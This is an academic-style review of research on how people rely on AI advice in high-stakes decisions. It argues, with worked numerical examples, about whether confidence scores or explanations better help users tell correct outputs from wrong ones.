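# Human reliance on AI advice in high-stakes decisions: uncertain outputs or opaque models?

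## AI advice, reliance, uncertainty and opacity: the terms

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person uses artificial intelligence to inform a decision. A model trained on past cases processes an X-ray, a loan application or a defendant's record and produces an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. This output is AI advice, which the person may accept or reject before making the final decision. Researchers and developers have proposed this arrangement for medicine, aviation, lending and criminal justice, where few institutions want to leave the whole decision to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

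The arrangement depends on people noticing the errors. In experiments, they often follow wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. A common view is that this happens because modern models are opaque, and that explaining their outputs would help. Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, instead attributed the difficulty to users not knowing whether the particular output before them is correct. Experiments can test whether explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice, provided that the terms distinguish a person's behaviour from the properties of the system.

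### Who decides, and what is at stake

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in two steps. The AI makes a recommendation about an individual case, possibly with an explanation. The person then makes the final decision based on the case, the recommendation and any explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and compares how researchers define good reliance. All the definitions assume that the person stays in control and is accountable for the result.

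A decision is high-stakes when a bad choice can have highly negative consequences (Zhang, 2025, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*). In a survey of earlier experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) count most tasks in law, medicine, education and finance as high-stakes and most leisure tasks as low-stakes. Among work tasks, hiring is high-stakes but sorting emails by topic is not. However, an experiment can use a high-stakes task without the real consequences. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and a crowd worker who misjudges a defendant's risk in an online study has no effect on what happens to the defendant. Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance in low-risk settings may not hold in high-risk ones.

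### Reliance, with a worked example

Reliance means acting on AI advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can have one without the other. A clerk with forty files to clear may follow a system she distrusts because checking its advice would take too long. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that influence reliance.

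Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in 1997, called these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The user accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

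| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 14 (overreliance) | 86 |
| User rejects | 8 (underreliance) | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| User's error rate | 8/80 = 10% | 14/20 = 70% | |
| Right final decisions | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Because the question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong output gives the right one. Final accuracy is therefore (72 + 6)/100, or 78%. The user corrected six of the AI's errors and introduced eight new ones. Someone who accepted every output would have reached 80% accuracy, with an overreliance rate of 100%.

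The usual reason for pairing a person with an AI is complementary performance, meaning that the pair does better than either would alone. If the user in the table would have been right in 70 cases without the AI, the AI has added eight right decisions, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

Final accuracy can also stay the same while the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong changes. Suppose the designers add an explanation and the user then accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 78%, but the user's acceptance rate has risen from 90% to 95% for right advice and from 70% to 90% for wrong advice. The explanation has made the user accept more advice and distinguish less well between right and wrong, but a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect.

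When a decision has more than two options, appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and otherwise they classify the image themselves. One is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI; the other is 50% accurate alone and reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI equally appropriately, but their final accuracy differs by 27 percentage points.

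### Judging reliance by the outcome or by what one could expect

Under the definitions above, whether reliance was appropriate depends on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld object that nobody can know this in advance. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told them apart. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI has chosen well even on the rare occasion when it errs.

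They instead judge reliance by whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would, and call this strategy-graded reliance. If that expectation rests only on past performance, the best policy is always to defer to whichever party has the better record, which can never outperform that party alone. To do better, the person must use information about the case at hand. For instance, experienced photographers know that automatic exposure is usually accurate but tends to err in snow, so they override it there.

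Some experimenters partly address the problem by asking participants for their own decision before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. It shows whether a person who ended up agreeing with the AI changed their mind or already held that view. Suppose that the user in the table, deciding alone, gave the same answer as the AI in 66 cases, of which 58 were right and 8 wrong. In the other 34 cases they disagreed, and the AI was right in 22 and the user in 12. If the user never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, then 8 of the 14 cases of overreliance were errors the user would have made anyway, and the user switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only six.

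Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a formal measure on these disagreements. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

In the example, the user sided with the AI 14 times when it was right and 6 times when it was wrong, so γ = 20/34, or 59%. Guo and colleagues compare this with an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be correct. Suppose this reasoner would side with the AI in 24 of the 34 disagreements and finish with 86 right decisions. If it could side with the AI only 20 times, as the user did, it might finish with 84. The user finished with 78, and so lost two right decisions by siding with the AI too rarely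 and six by siding with it in the wrong cases.

On this measure the user relies on the AI too little, although the table shows an overreliance rate of 70%. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published studies: teams that scored below the AI alone seemed to need to rely on it more, but most of their lost performance came from accepting wrong advice. Separating the two losses helps in choosing a remedy. Telling users how accurate the system is may correct how often they follow it, but they need other help deciding when to follow it.

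Zhang considers the framework's assumptions about how people decide strong and so far unvalidated, and notes that experimenters often cannot tell how to apply the expectation-based definition. The thesis therefore keeps the outcome-based count and tries to limit its faults by choosing tasks that involve no chance. Most of the experimental literature also counts outcomes, so its overreliance rates describe how decisions turned out and do not by themselves show that anyone behaved unreasonably.

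### Reliability, confidence, output uncertainty and opacity

Reliability is how often the system's outputs are correct, overall or for a given type of case. Model confidence is the probability the system assigns to its output being correct. Output uncertainty is the user's uncertainty about whether a particular output is correct. Opacity is the user's inability to see or follow how the model reached its output.

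These terms are easy to confuse, but a loan example shows how they differ. A bank's model recommends approving or declining each application. Its recommendations are right in 80 of 100 cases, and it prints "80%" beside every one. The loan officer cannot see how the model works and has doubts about its advice to decline the applicant in front of her.

- Reliability changes if a recession begins and the recommendations are now right in only 65 of 100 cases. The printed figure is the same, the model is as hard to see into as before, and the officer, who has not heard the news, has the same doubts.
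- Model confidence changes if a software update prints "95%" beside the same recommendations. An officer who never looks at the figure is no more and no less sure.
- Output uncertainty changes if the applicant's employer telephones to say that the income on the form lacks a zero. The officer can now be fairly sure that the advice is wrong, and nothing about the system has changed.
- Opacity changes if the bank gives her the model's formula, a table of points that she can add up by hand. She can follow every step and still cannot say whether this applicant will repay.

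A confidence figure can reduce the officer's uncertainty only if it carries information about the case. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Before the recession, the bank's model was perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination, because it printed the same number on right and wrong recommendations. Real systems can also fail on calibration, and Zhang notes that AI can often be wrong with high confidence.

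### Three forms of explanation

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops methods for producing explanations. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough for a person to read directly. Deep learning models, which pass data through many layers of artificial neurons, generally can't be read this way, so developers use methods that approximate the model's logic after the fact. Lai and colleagues report doubts about how faithful those approximations are. In other systems, the model writes a rationale in ordinary language.

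A feature-based explanation shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output: "The low credit score counted most against this applicant, and the steady income counted slightly in favour." An example-based explanation shows cases from the training data that resemble the current one: "Of the five past borrowers most like this applicant, four defaulted." A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000.

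*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) points out that counterfactuals leave the model a black box, since the method only varies inputs and observes outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that the stated change is sufficient but not necessary to reverse a refusal, so one refusal can have several true counterfactuals, such as a smaller debt or a better-paid job. Either might help the applicant decide what to do next. The loan officer, however, needs to know whether the refusal is correct, and knowing the model's threshold does not tell her whether the applicant would repay.

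More generally, Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's output gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who already has both. If it helps an actual person, it does so by drawing their attention to information they had but did not use.

### Automation bias and the human supervisor

People relied too heavily on machines well before machine learning. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring, repeats Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias as the habit of letting a machine's cues replace one's own careful search for information. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured both with 120 participants, who prescribed medicines with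 or without software alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article on process plants and flight decks, describes the underlying difficulty. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions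 to accept.

The half-hour limit applies less to a doctor who receives advice one patient at a time, since each case calls for a decision, but the doctor still faces the full problem of judging a more capable system. Bainbridge also anticipated the call for transparency. If operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps back to where the disagreement begins.

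## The argument that uncertain outputs, not opaque models, are the users' problem

Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that their operators could follow, and much research on explainable AI rests on the same idea. In a position paper for a 2021 workshop, Zhang and Hußmann asked why people should need to understand AI when they get along well with many machines they do not understand. They argued that the users' real difficulty is output uncertainty, and that opacity only adds to it. The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its case rests on two everyday examples.

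### Car brakes and an email sorter

The argument starts from the premise that people turn to AI when programmers cannot state the exact criteria for a correct result that ordinary software needs. Examples include diagnosing an illness and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where human experts rely partly on experience and gut feeling. Since nobody can fully specify the right answer to such problems in advance, an AI system will sometimes be wrong.

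Car brakes show that opacity by itself need not trouble anyone. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, although their lives depend on them. They don't ask for an explanation, because they are sure the car will slow when they press the pedal and won't brake otherwise.

The email sorter, by contrast, is transparent but has uncertain outputs. It files messages by a few visible rules about sender, keywords and time, so the user can work out why any message went where it did. However, the rules only roughly match how she would sort her own mail, and she can't be sure that nothing has been misfiled unless she checks the folders by hand.

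A user who reads that a mail filter sends every message containing "invoice" to the accounts folder can foresee that a friend's joke about an invoice will go there too. But she still doesn't know whether today's mail contains such a joke. Zhang and Hußmann therefore separate output uncertainty from unpredictability. Similarly, someone who needs to roll a six knows the exact odds but still doesn't know what the next throw will be.

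From these examples, and from experiments in which confidence scores helped users more than explanations did, Zhang and Hußmann conclude that output uncertainty is the actual problem. The examples alone show only that the difficulty and opacity can each occur without the other. The same is true of lung cancer and smoking, yet smoking is a major cause of lung cancer. Experiments are needed to determine how much opacity contributes to a doctor's doubts, and Zhang and Hußmann themselves call opacity a major contributing factor.

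The brakes are also opaque only to the driver, not to engineers, and the driver finds out at once if they fail. A bank, by contrast, waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that deep neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them, which makes their mistakes hard to anticipate. His example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

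So drivers may be able to ignore how brakes work only because engineers understand them. This is consistent with Zhang and Hußmann's claim, which covers only end users, such as pilots flying with AI assistance or physicians making diagnoses with it. They write that different considerations might apply to developers and regulators.

### Whether a good record is enough

Philosophers had already asked whether anyone should use an opaque system for serious decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London observed that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work. He argued that where the underlying causes are not understood, putting explainability ahead of accuracy harms patients, because some go undiagnosed and others undergo unnecessary tests.

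Durán and Jongsma developed a theory of justification along these lines, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). It holds that a doctor can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose if a reliable system calculated it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A high test score isn't enough. Developers must also have built and maintained the system by sound methods, and its output must be a reasonable indicator for the decision. Buijsman illustrates the last requirement with a program that scores people's criminality from facial photographs. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts do not regard facial structure as a sign of criminality.

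These philosophers agree with Zhang and Hußmann that a user doesn't need to see inside the model, but they are answering a different question. A tested record may justify a hospital in adopting a system that is right in 80% of cases, but the doctor can't tell from that record which patients are in the other 20%.

Unlike London, Rudin wants models for high-stakes decisions to be simple enough to read, rather than opaque with explanations added afterwards. Users of an opaque model with an added explanation have to wonder about the explanation as well as the advice. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data such as credit records. Where she is right, nobody has to make London's choice between accuracy and explainability. The comparisons Buijsman cites partly support her, since they show no clear inverse relation between the two.

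Fok and Weld, however, cite two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with readable models than with opaque ones that came with explanations. A readable model can help in a particular case. For example, a judge might notice that it has counted the conviction of someone else with the same name. But the email sorter is also readable, and its user still has to open the folders.

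Buijsman also objects to London's position on the grounds that, when a person makes the final decision, its accuracy can differ from the system's. He cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one. This is good evidence that a more accurate system doesn't always lead to better decisions. It doesn't show that explanations would have kept the recruiters alert, and Buijsman acknowledges that feature-based and counterfactual explanations have improved reliance little or not at all.

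### What it is worth to know which cases are hard

A person could improve on the AI without seeing inside it. Suppose the AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases. Sixty are easy for the AI, and it is right in 95% of them. It is right in only 57.5% of the other 40, for a total of 80 correct answers. A person who knows which cases are easy for the AI can accept its advice on those and decide the rest herself.

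| Who decides | Right on 60 easy cases | Right on 40 hard cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| AI decides easy cases; person is right on 70% of hard ones | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| AI decides easy cases; person is right on 55% of hard ones | 57 | 22 | 79 |

The person who is right 70% of the time makes five more correct decisions without having to detect any errors. She could learn which cases are hard from a confidence figure, a test report or her own observation that the system does badly on blurred scans. She doesn't need to understand how the model works to use any of these.

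She gains only if she does better than the AI on its hard cases, which here means being right more than 57.5% of the time. At 55%, dividing the work results in one fewer correct decision. People are most likely to do better than the AI on these cases when they have information that the AI lacks. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, a study of how hospitals plan the length of operations, notes that physicians often have contextual knowledge unavailable to the AI.

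The person must also judge her own ability, since someone who is right only 55% of the time should leave the hard cases to the AI. Research on explanations has paid little attention to this self-assessment. According to *Knowing (Not) to Know*, earlier studies mainly examined how explanations affect people's thinking about a task, and had not yet linked explanations to how people think about their own thinking.

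Mistakes in sorting the cases also reduce the number of correct decisions. Suppose the person takes over 32 of the 40 hard cases, but also 12 easy ones that she wrongly thinks are hard, and is right 70% of the time on both. She gains four correct decisions on the hard cases and loses three on the easy ones, for a total of 81 correct decisions. A rough idea of where the AI fails may therefore help very little when the AI is much better than the person on the other cases.

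### What an explanation has to add

The same reasoning shows when an explanation can help. For any case, let p be the probability that the AI's answer is correct and q the probability that the person's own answer is, both given what she can see. If she always goes with whichever is more likely to be correct, then

expected accuracy = E[max(p, q)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. An explanation can raise this only by changing p or q. To change p, it has to carry information about whether the AI is right. To change q, it has to improve her own judgement.

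Suppose the explanation looks sound in 20 of the 40 hard cases, and the AI is right in 16 of those. In the other 20 the explanation looks doubtful, and the AI is right in seven. The person who is right in 70% of hard cases can accept the 20 sound-looking outputs and decide the other 20 herself. She then gets 16 + 14 = 30 hard cases right instead of 28, and 87 cases right overall. Even the person who is right in only 55% of hard cases gets 84 right overall.

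An explanation might instead show a doctor a shadow on the scan that she had overlooked. If it raised her own accuracy on the hard cases from 55% to 70%, her total would rise from 79 to 85, even if the explanation looked the same whether the output was right or wrong.

An explanation that does neither of these things can't improve the decisions of someone who already chooses as well as she can, but it may change what a less careful person does. The person who wrongly insists on deciding the hard cases herself, at 55% accuracy, would get one more decision right if a persuasive explanation made her accept all of the AI's advice. A plain instruction to follow the AI would have the same effect.

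### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld make the related claim that explanations can produce complementary performance to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Someone who could verify every output in the example would keep the AI's 80 right answers and redo the 20 wrong ones. If she got 70% of those right, she would finish with 94 right answers.

Fok and Weld use a maze as their main example. An AI advises a person on whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and without more information she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights its path, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. The check can only confirm that a path exists, since a highlighted path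 that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other way out.

Whether an explanation lets a person check the AI's answer depends on the question as much as on the type of explanation. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. Highlighting the path to the recommended exit is of little use, because the person also needs to see the shortest paths to the other two. A person can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may give a negative verdict in the last line.

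Psychologists had studied something similar in human groups. One member can persuade the others of a correct answer if the group shares a system of rules or concepts, has enough information and can recognise a correct answer. The member who has solved the problem also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution. Mathematical puzzles often meet these conditions, unlike questions of taste or moral judgement.

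Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from 25 published studies of AI explanations. In five of the tasks, a maze task and four kinds of question answering, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In three of them, the person and AI together also did better than either alone, but it is unclear whether the explanation contributed, because recommendations with confidence scores had produced the same result.

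The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations, from studies whose results were already public. The five successful tasks also have settled answers that a lay person can recognise. Pretrial detention, lending, recidivism prediction and sepsis treatment are among the tasks on which explanations neither allowed verification nor produced complementary performance.

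Explanations sometimes expose an AI's bad reasoning. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because the reasons behind an AI's mistakes often look credible. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects its advice may throw away a correct diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis was wrong, she has to work out the right one from the beginning.

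They also argue that, for a single decision, it is largely irrelevant whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model works. The weights of a large linear model describe it perfectly, but nobody can use them to check an answer. A justification written afterwards may misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still contain a proof that the reader can follow.

Explanations also cannot verify predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet. If explanations could help only through verification, they would have little to offer in courts and banks. But the person in the arithmetic above reached 85 correct decisions without verifying any answer, by learning where the AI was weak. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so the two accounts are compatible, but for decisions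 about the future the only information available is the weaker kind, about where the AI tends to be wrong.

### A model in which explanations cut one error and add another

The economists' version of the question assumes that attention takes effort. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper in *Management Science*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt built a mathematical model of a person who receives a machine's prediction and decides how closely to examine the case. The prediction is correct when the machine's reasoning is sound and no better than a coin toss otherwise. An explanation is a signal about whether the reasoning is sound, and its quality, ξ, is the probability that the signal is right. At ξ = 50% the signal carries no information, and at ξ = 100% it is perfect.

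The person combines the prediction and the explanation into a degree of belief. If she is sure enough, she decides at once. If not, she examines the case until her chance of being right reaches

e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

where λ is the cost of attention. The harder the case, or the less time she has, the higher λ is and the sooner she settles.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and that a machine's reasoning is sound half the time, so its predictions are right in 75% of cases. With λ = 0.5, the person wants to be about 88% sure. The formulas give these results for 1,000 decisions.

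| Quality of the explanation (ξ) | Right decisions | Overreliance errors | Underreliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 881 | 99 | 20 |
| 70% | 881 | 99 | 20 |
| 90% | 915 | 59 | 26 |
| 100% | 940 | 30 | 30 |

At 70%, a favourable explanation makes her 85% sure. That is still below 88%, so she examines the case anyway and does as well as before. At 90%, a favourable explanation makes her 95% sure, so she accepts the prediction without examining the case and is right more often than if she had examined it.

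Underreliance rises because a user who sees an unfavourable explanation gives the prediction little weight, even though it may still be correct, as even a coin toss is half the time. Fok and Weld describe this case, in which the AI is right for a bad reason. Boyacı and colleagues prove that overreliance remains the larger error until the explanation is perfect, when the two errors are equal.

The effort of reading an explanation matters too. In one example, an AI gives its route through a maze as a long string of written directions, such as "down, left, down, left, up", instead of a highlighted line. The information is the same, but if reading the directions takes too much effort, the person does better to ignore them.

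Two results in *Beyond the Black Box* are discouraging for high-stakes work. Explanations have a larger relative effect when the stakes are lower. Good explanations can also add to a person's mental effort when she is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the machine, which is when she most needs help.

In the model, an explanation is a signal about whether the prediction is sound, so it is informative unless ξ is 50%. The model therefore does not show that actual explanations help anyone. Only measurement can establish whether a list of influential features on a loan application has a ξ of 50% or 90%. The model does show that, even on this favourable definition, a weak signal may leave decisions unchanged.

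### Does opacity cause the uncertainty?

Defenders of explanations can accept everything so far and reply that users are uncertain because the model is opaque. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that when people can't see how an AI reached a prediction, they find it hard to check the prediction against what they know about the field. On this view, opacity causes the uncertainty about outputs, and Zhang and Hußmann have identified only the effect.

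The lung scan shows that this is sometimes true. A doctor who sees that the system relied on a mark outside the lung learns something about that output. But opacity is the cause only if the model's reasoning contains something that distinguishes its right outputs from its wrong ones, and the user knows enough to recognise it. The email sorter applies the same rule to the invoice and the joke, so its reasoning contains nothing like that.

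Much of the uncertainty also comes from sources other than opacity. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 papers and sorts the sources of uncertainty into the data, the model, the explanation method and the human user. Opacity is one of the sources listed under the model. A faulty sensor, a group of patients missing from the training data or a change in the population since training can make an output wrong however well the user understands the model. Explanation methods add uncertainty when they misrepresent the model. Förster and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied these sources separately, so the review doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from opacity.

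Buijsman's stronger reply is that in several of the experiments where explanations failed to improve decisions, they also failed to help people predict what the AI would do with new inputs. If grasping an explanation means being able to predict better, those participants never understood the model. In that case, the experiments show that current methods do not remove opacity, but they don't test whether removing it would improve decisions. He points to a few studies in which overreliance fell and performance improved when researchers designed explanations to make the AI's advice easy to check for the task at hand.

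This is a fair criticism of any claim that opacity has been ruled out. But it would be impossible to test if every explanation that failed to improve decisions were therefore assumed to have explained nothing. A proper test would measure whether people who demonstrably understand a model catch more of its errors. The successful studies that Buijsman mentions don't favor either view, because they used explanations that make an answer easier to check, which is what Fok and Weld recommend.

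Designers can try to reduce users' uncertainty without opening the model, whereas they would have to open it if opacity were the only cause. In the arithmetic example, a list of the AI's hard cases was enough. Opacity may well cause part of the uncertainty in a given hospital or court, but other ways of reducing it can still be easier.

### Reasons to explain that remain

This argument does not apply to uses of explanations beyond individual decisions. Developers use them to find faults in a model, such as a spurious pattern it has learned because the pattern happens to work on its training data. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to such work, and to audits, than to helping someone decide a case. Experts might also learn from a model that outperforms them, if its explanations reveal patterns they had missed.

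People affected by a decision have different needs. A rejected loan applicant who suspects an error in her file needs to see the data. If the data are correct but she objects to the reasoning, Buijsman argues, she needs to know what the reasoning was. So does an institution that wants to prevent a mistake from recurring. But some problems can be found without an explanation. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argued that statistics on outcomes are enough to detect discrimination, even when nobody can see how the model works.

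Other philosophers defend explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) bases this right on people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves, both to plan ahead under a system of rules and to hold someone to account afterwards. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2024) argues that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others must give them an explanation for that power to be legitimate. These arguments would hold even if explanations never corrected a decision, so experiments on reliance can't refute them.

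The European AI Act also explicitly requires transparency, explainability and human oversight in high-risk applications, according to Förster and colleagues. Fok and Weld read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to explanation when automated decisions significantly affect them.

An institution can meet some of these demands without making the model transparent. In Buijsman's view, people are owed an explanation of the decision, which need not include an explanation of the AI. A loan officer who examines an application herself and refuses it because the income would not cover the repayments can give the applicant that reason, whatever the model computed. If she refuses only because the model recommended refusal, she has no reason of her own to give.

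## Experiments that compare confidence scores with explanations

If Zhang and Hußmann are right that output uncertainty is the main difficulty, a confidence score should be better than an explanation at helping people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers have tested this mostly with lay people online, who were paid a few dollars to guess strangers' incomes or judge reviews, so the findings may not apply in a clinic or a court.

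### A confidence score for income predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants judged whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each attribute, they saw the chance, out of ten, that someone who shared it earned more than that amount. A machine-learning model trained on the same census gave the advice.

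After 20 practice trials, each participant completed 40 more. In each trial, they made their own prediction, saw the AI's information, chose between their own answer and the model's, and then learned the correct one. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues varied three features of the task in every combination, which produced eight groups of nine participants. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. Half worked with a model that left out marital status and were told that they had this extra information.

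Each participant received eight trials from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% to 90–100%, because a random sample of cases would have contained few low-confidence outputs. This selection lowered the model's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test cases to 75%. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time.

Showing the confidence score changed how often participants took the AI's answer. Without the score, they took the answer about equally often at every confidence level. With the score, they took the answer much more often when the model was over 80% confident, and if anything slightly less often when it was under 60% confident. The interaction between showing the score and confidence level was significant (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The pattern was the same among participants who could not see the AI's prediction, so the score alone was enough to guide them. Because the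 model's confidence matched its accuracy well, participants who saw the score relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right.

Yet the participants' final answers were no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and the participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Those who rejected a low-confidence output therefore replaced it with an answer that was, on average, slightly less accurate. When the model was confident and following it improved accuracy, most participants already agreed with it.

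There was also little accuracy to gain. Let H be a person's accuracy alone, A the AI's accuracy and γ, as before, the share of disagreements in which she sides with the AI. If γ is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and she keeps any answer they share, then

final accuracy = H + γ(A − H)

If people alone are 65% accurate and the model is 75% accurate, following the AI in an additional 20% of disagreements raises accuracy by only two percentage points. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 36 people in each half and 40 trials per person can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so the result is compatible with a small improvement. The result is also weak evidence about people who know things the model does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to create that situation by leaving marital status out of the model, but the reduced model was still 83% accurate.

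### An explanation group of nine people

For a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and showed them an explanation instead of a confidence score. The explanation was a bar chart of features, with orange bars for attributes that pointed to a high income and blue bars for those that pointed to a low one. The researchers compared this group with the matching nine people from the first experiment who had seen a confidence score and the nine who had seen only the prediction.

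Participants with the chart followed the AI about equally often at all confidence levels, much like those who saw only the prediction. Participants with the confidence score switched to the AI's answer more often than either of the other groups. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, although it was lowest with the chart.

The score's effect was large enough to appear even in groups of nine, which is some evidence that the score works better than this chart at steering people towards the more reliable outputs. The chart's lack of effect is much weaker evidence, because even if all the participants had been equally skilled, groups of this size could reliably reveal only a difference in accuracy of about ten points or more, and ten points is the whole gap between the participants and the model. Zhang and colleagues also recruited the nine people who saw the chart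 separately instead of assigning participants at random to see the chart or the score, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The chart did contain some information about confidence, since orange and blue bars of nearly equal total length meant that the model's confidence was low. But participants had to add up the bars to notice this, whereas the score showed it as a single number. Boyacı and colleagues' model, in which attention takes effort, allows for such a case, where information is available but too much work to extract.

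### Explanations added to a confidence score

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI would have done better alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for instance, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Because the AI was 36 points more accurate than people, following it in another 20% of the disagreements would add about seven points to accuracy, even if people could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues noted that explanations in this study did make people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

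Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, so that following the AI more often would not by itself improve accuracy. Accuracy could rise only if people sided with the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

The studies involved 1,626 people and three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written justifications for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and some from human experts.

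People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone in every condition, including the one with only a confidence score. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on this. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but not more selectively. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the net change was minimal.

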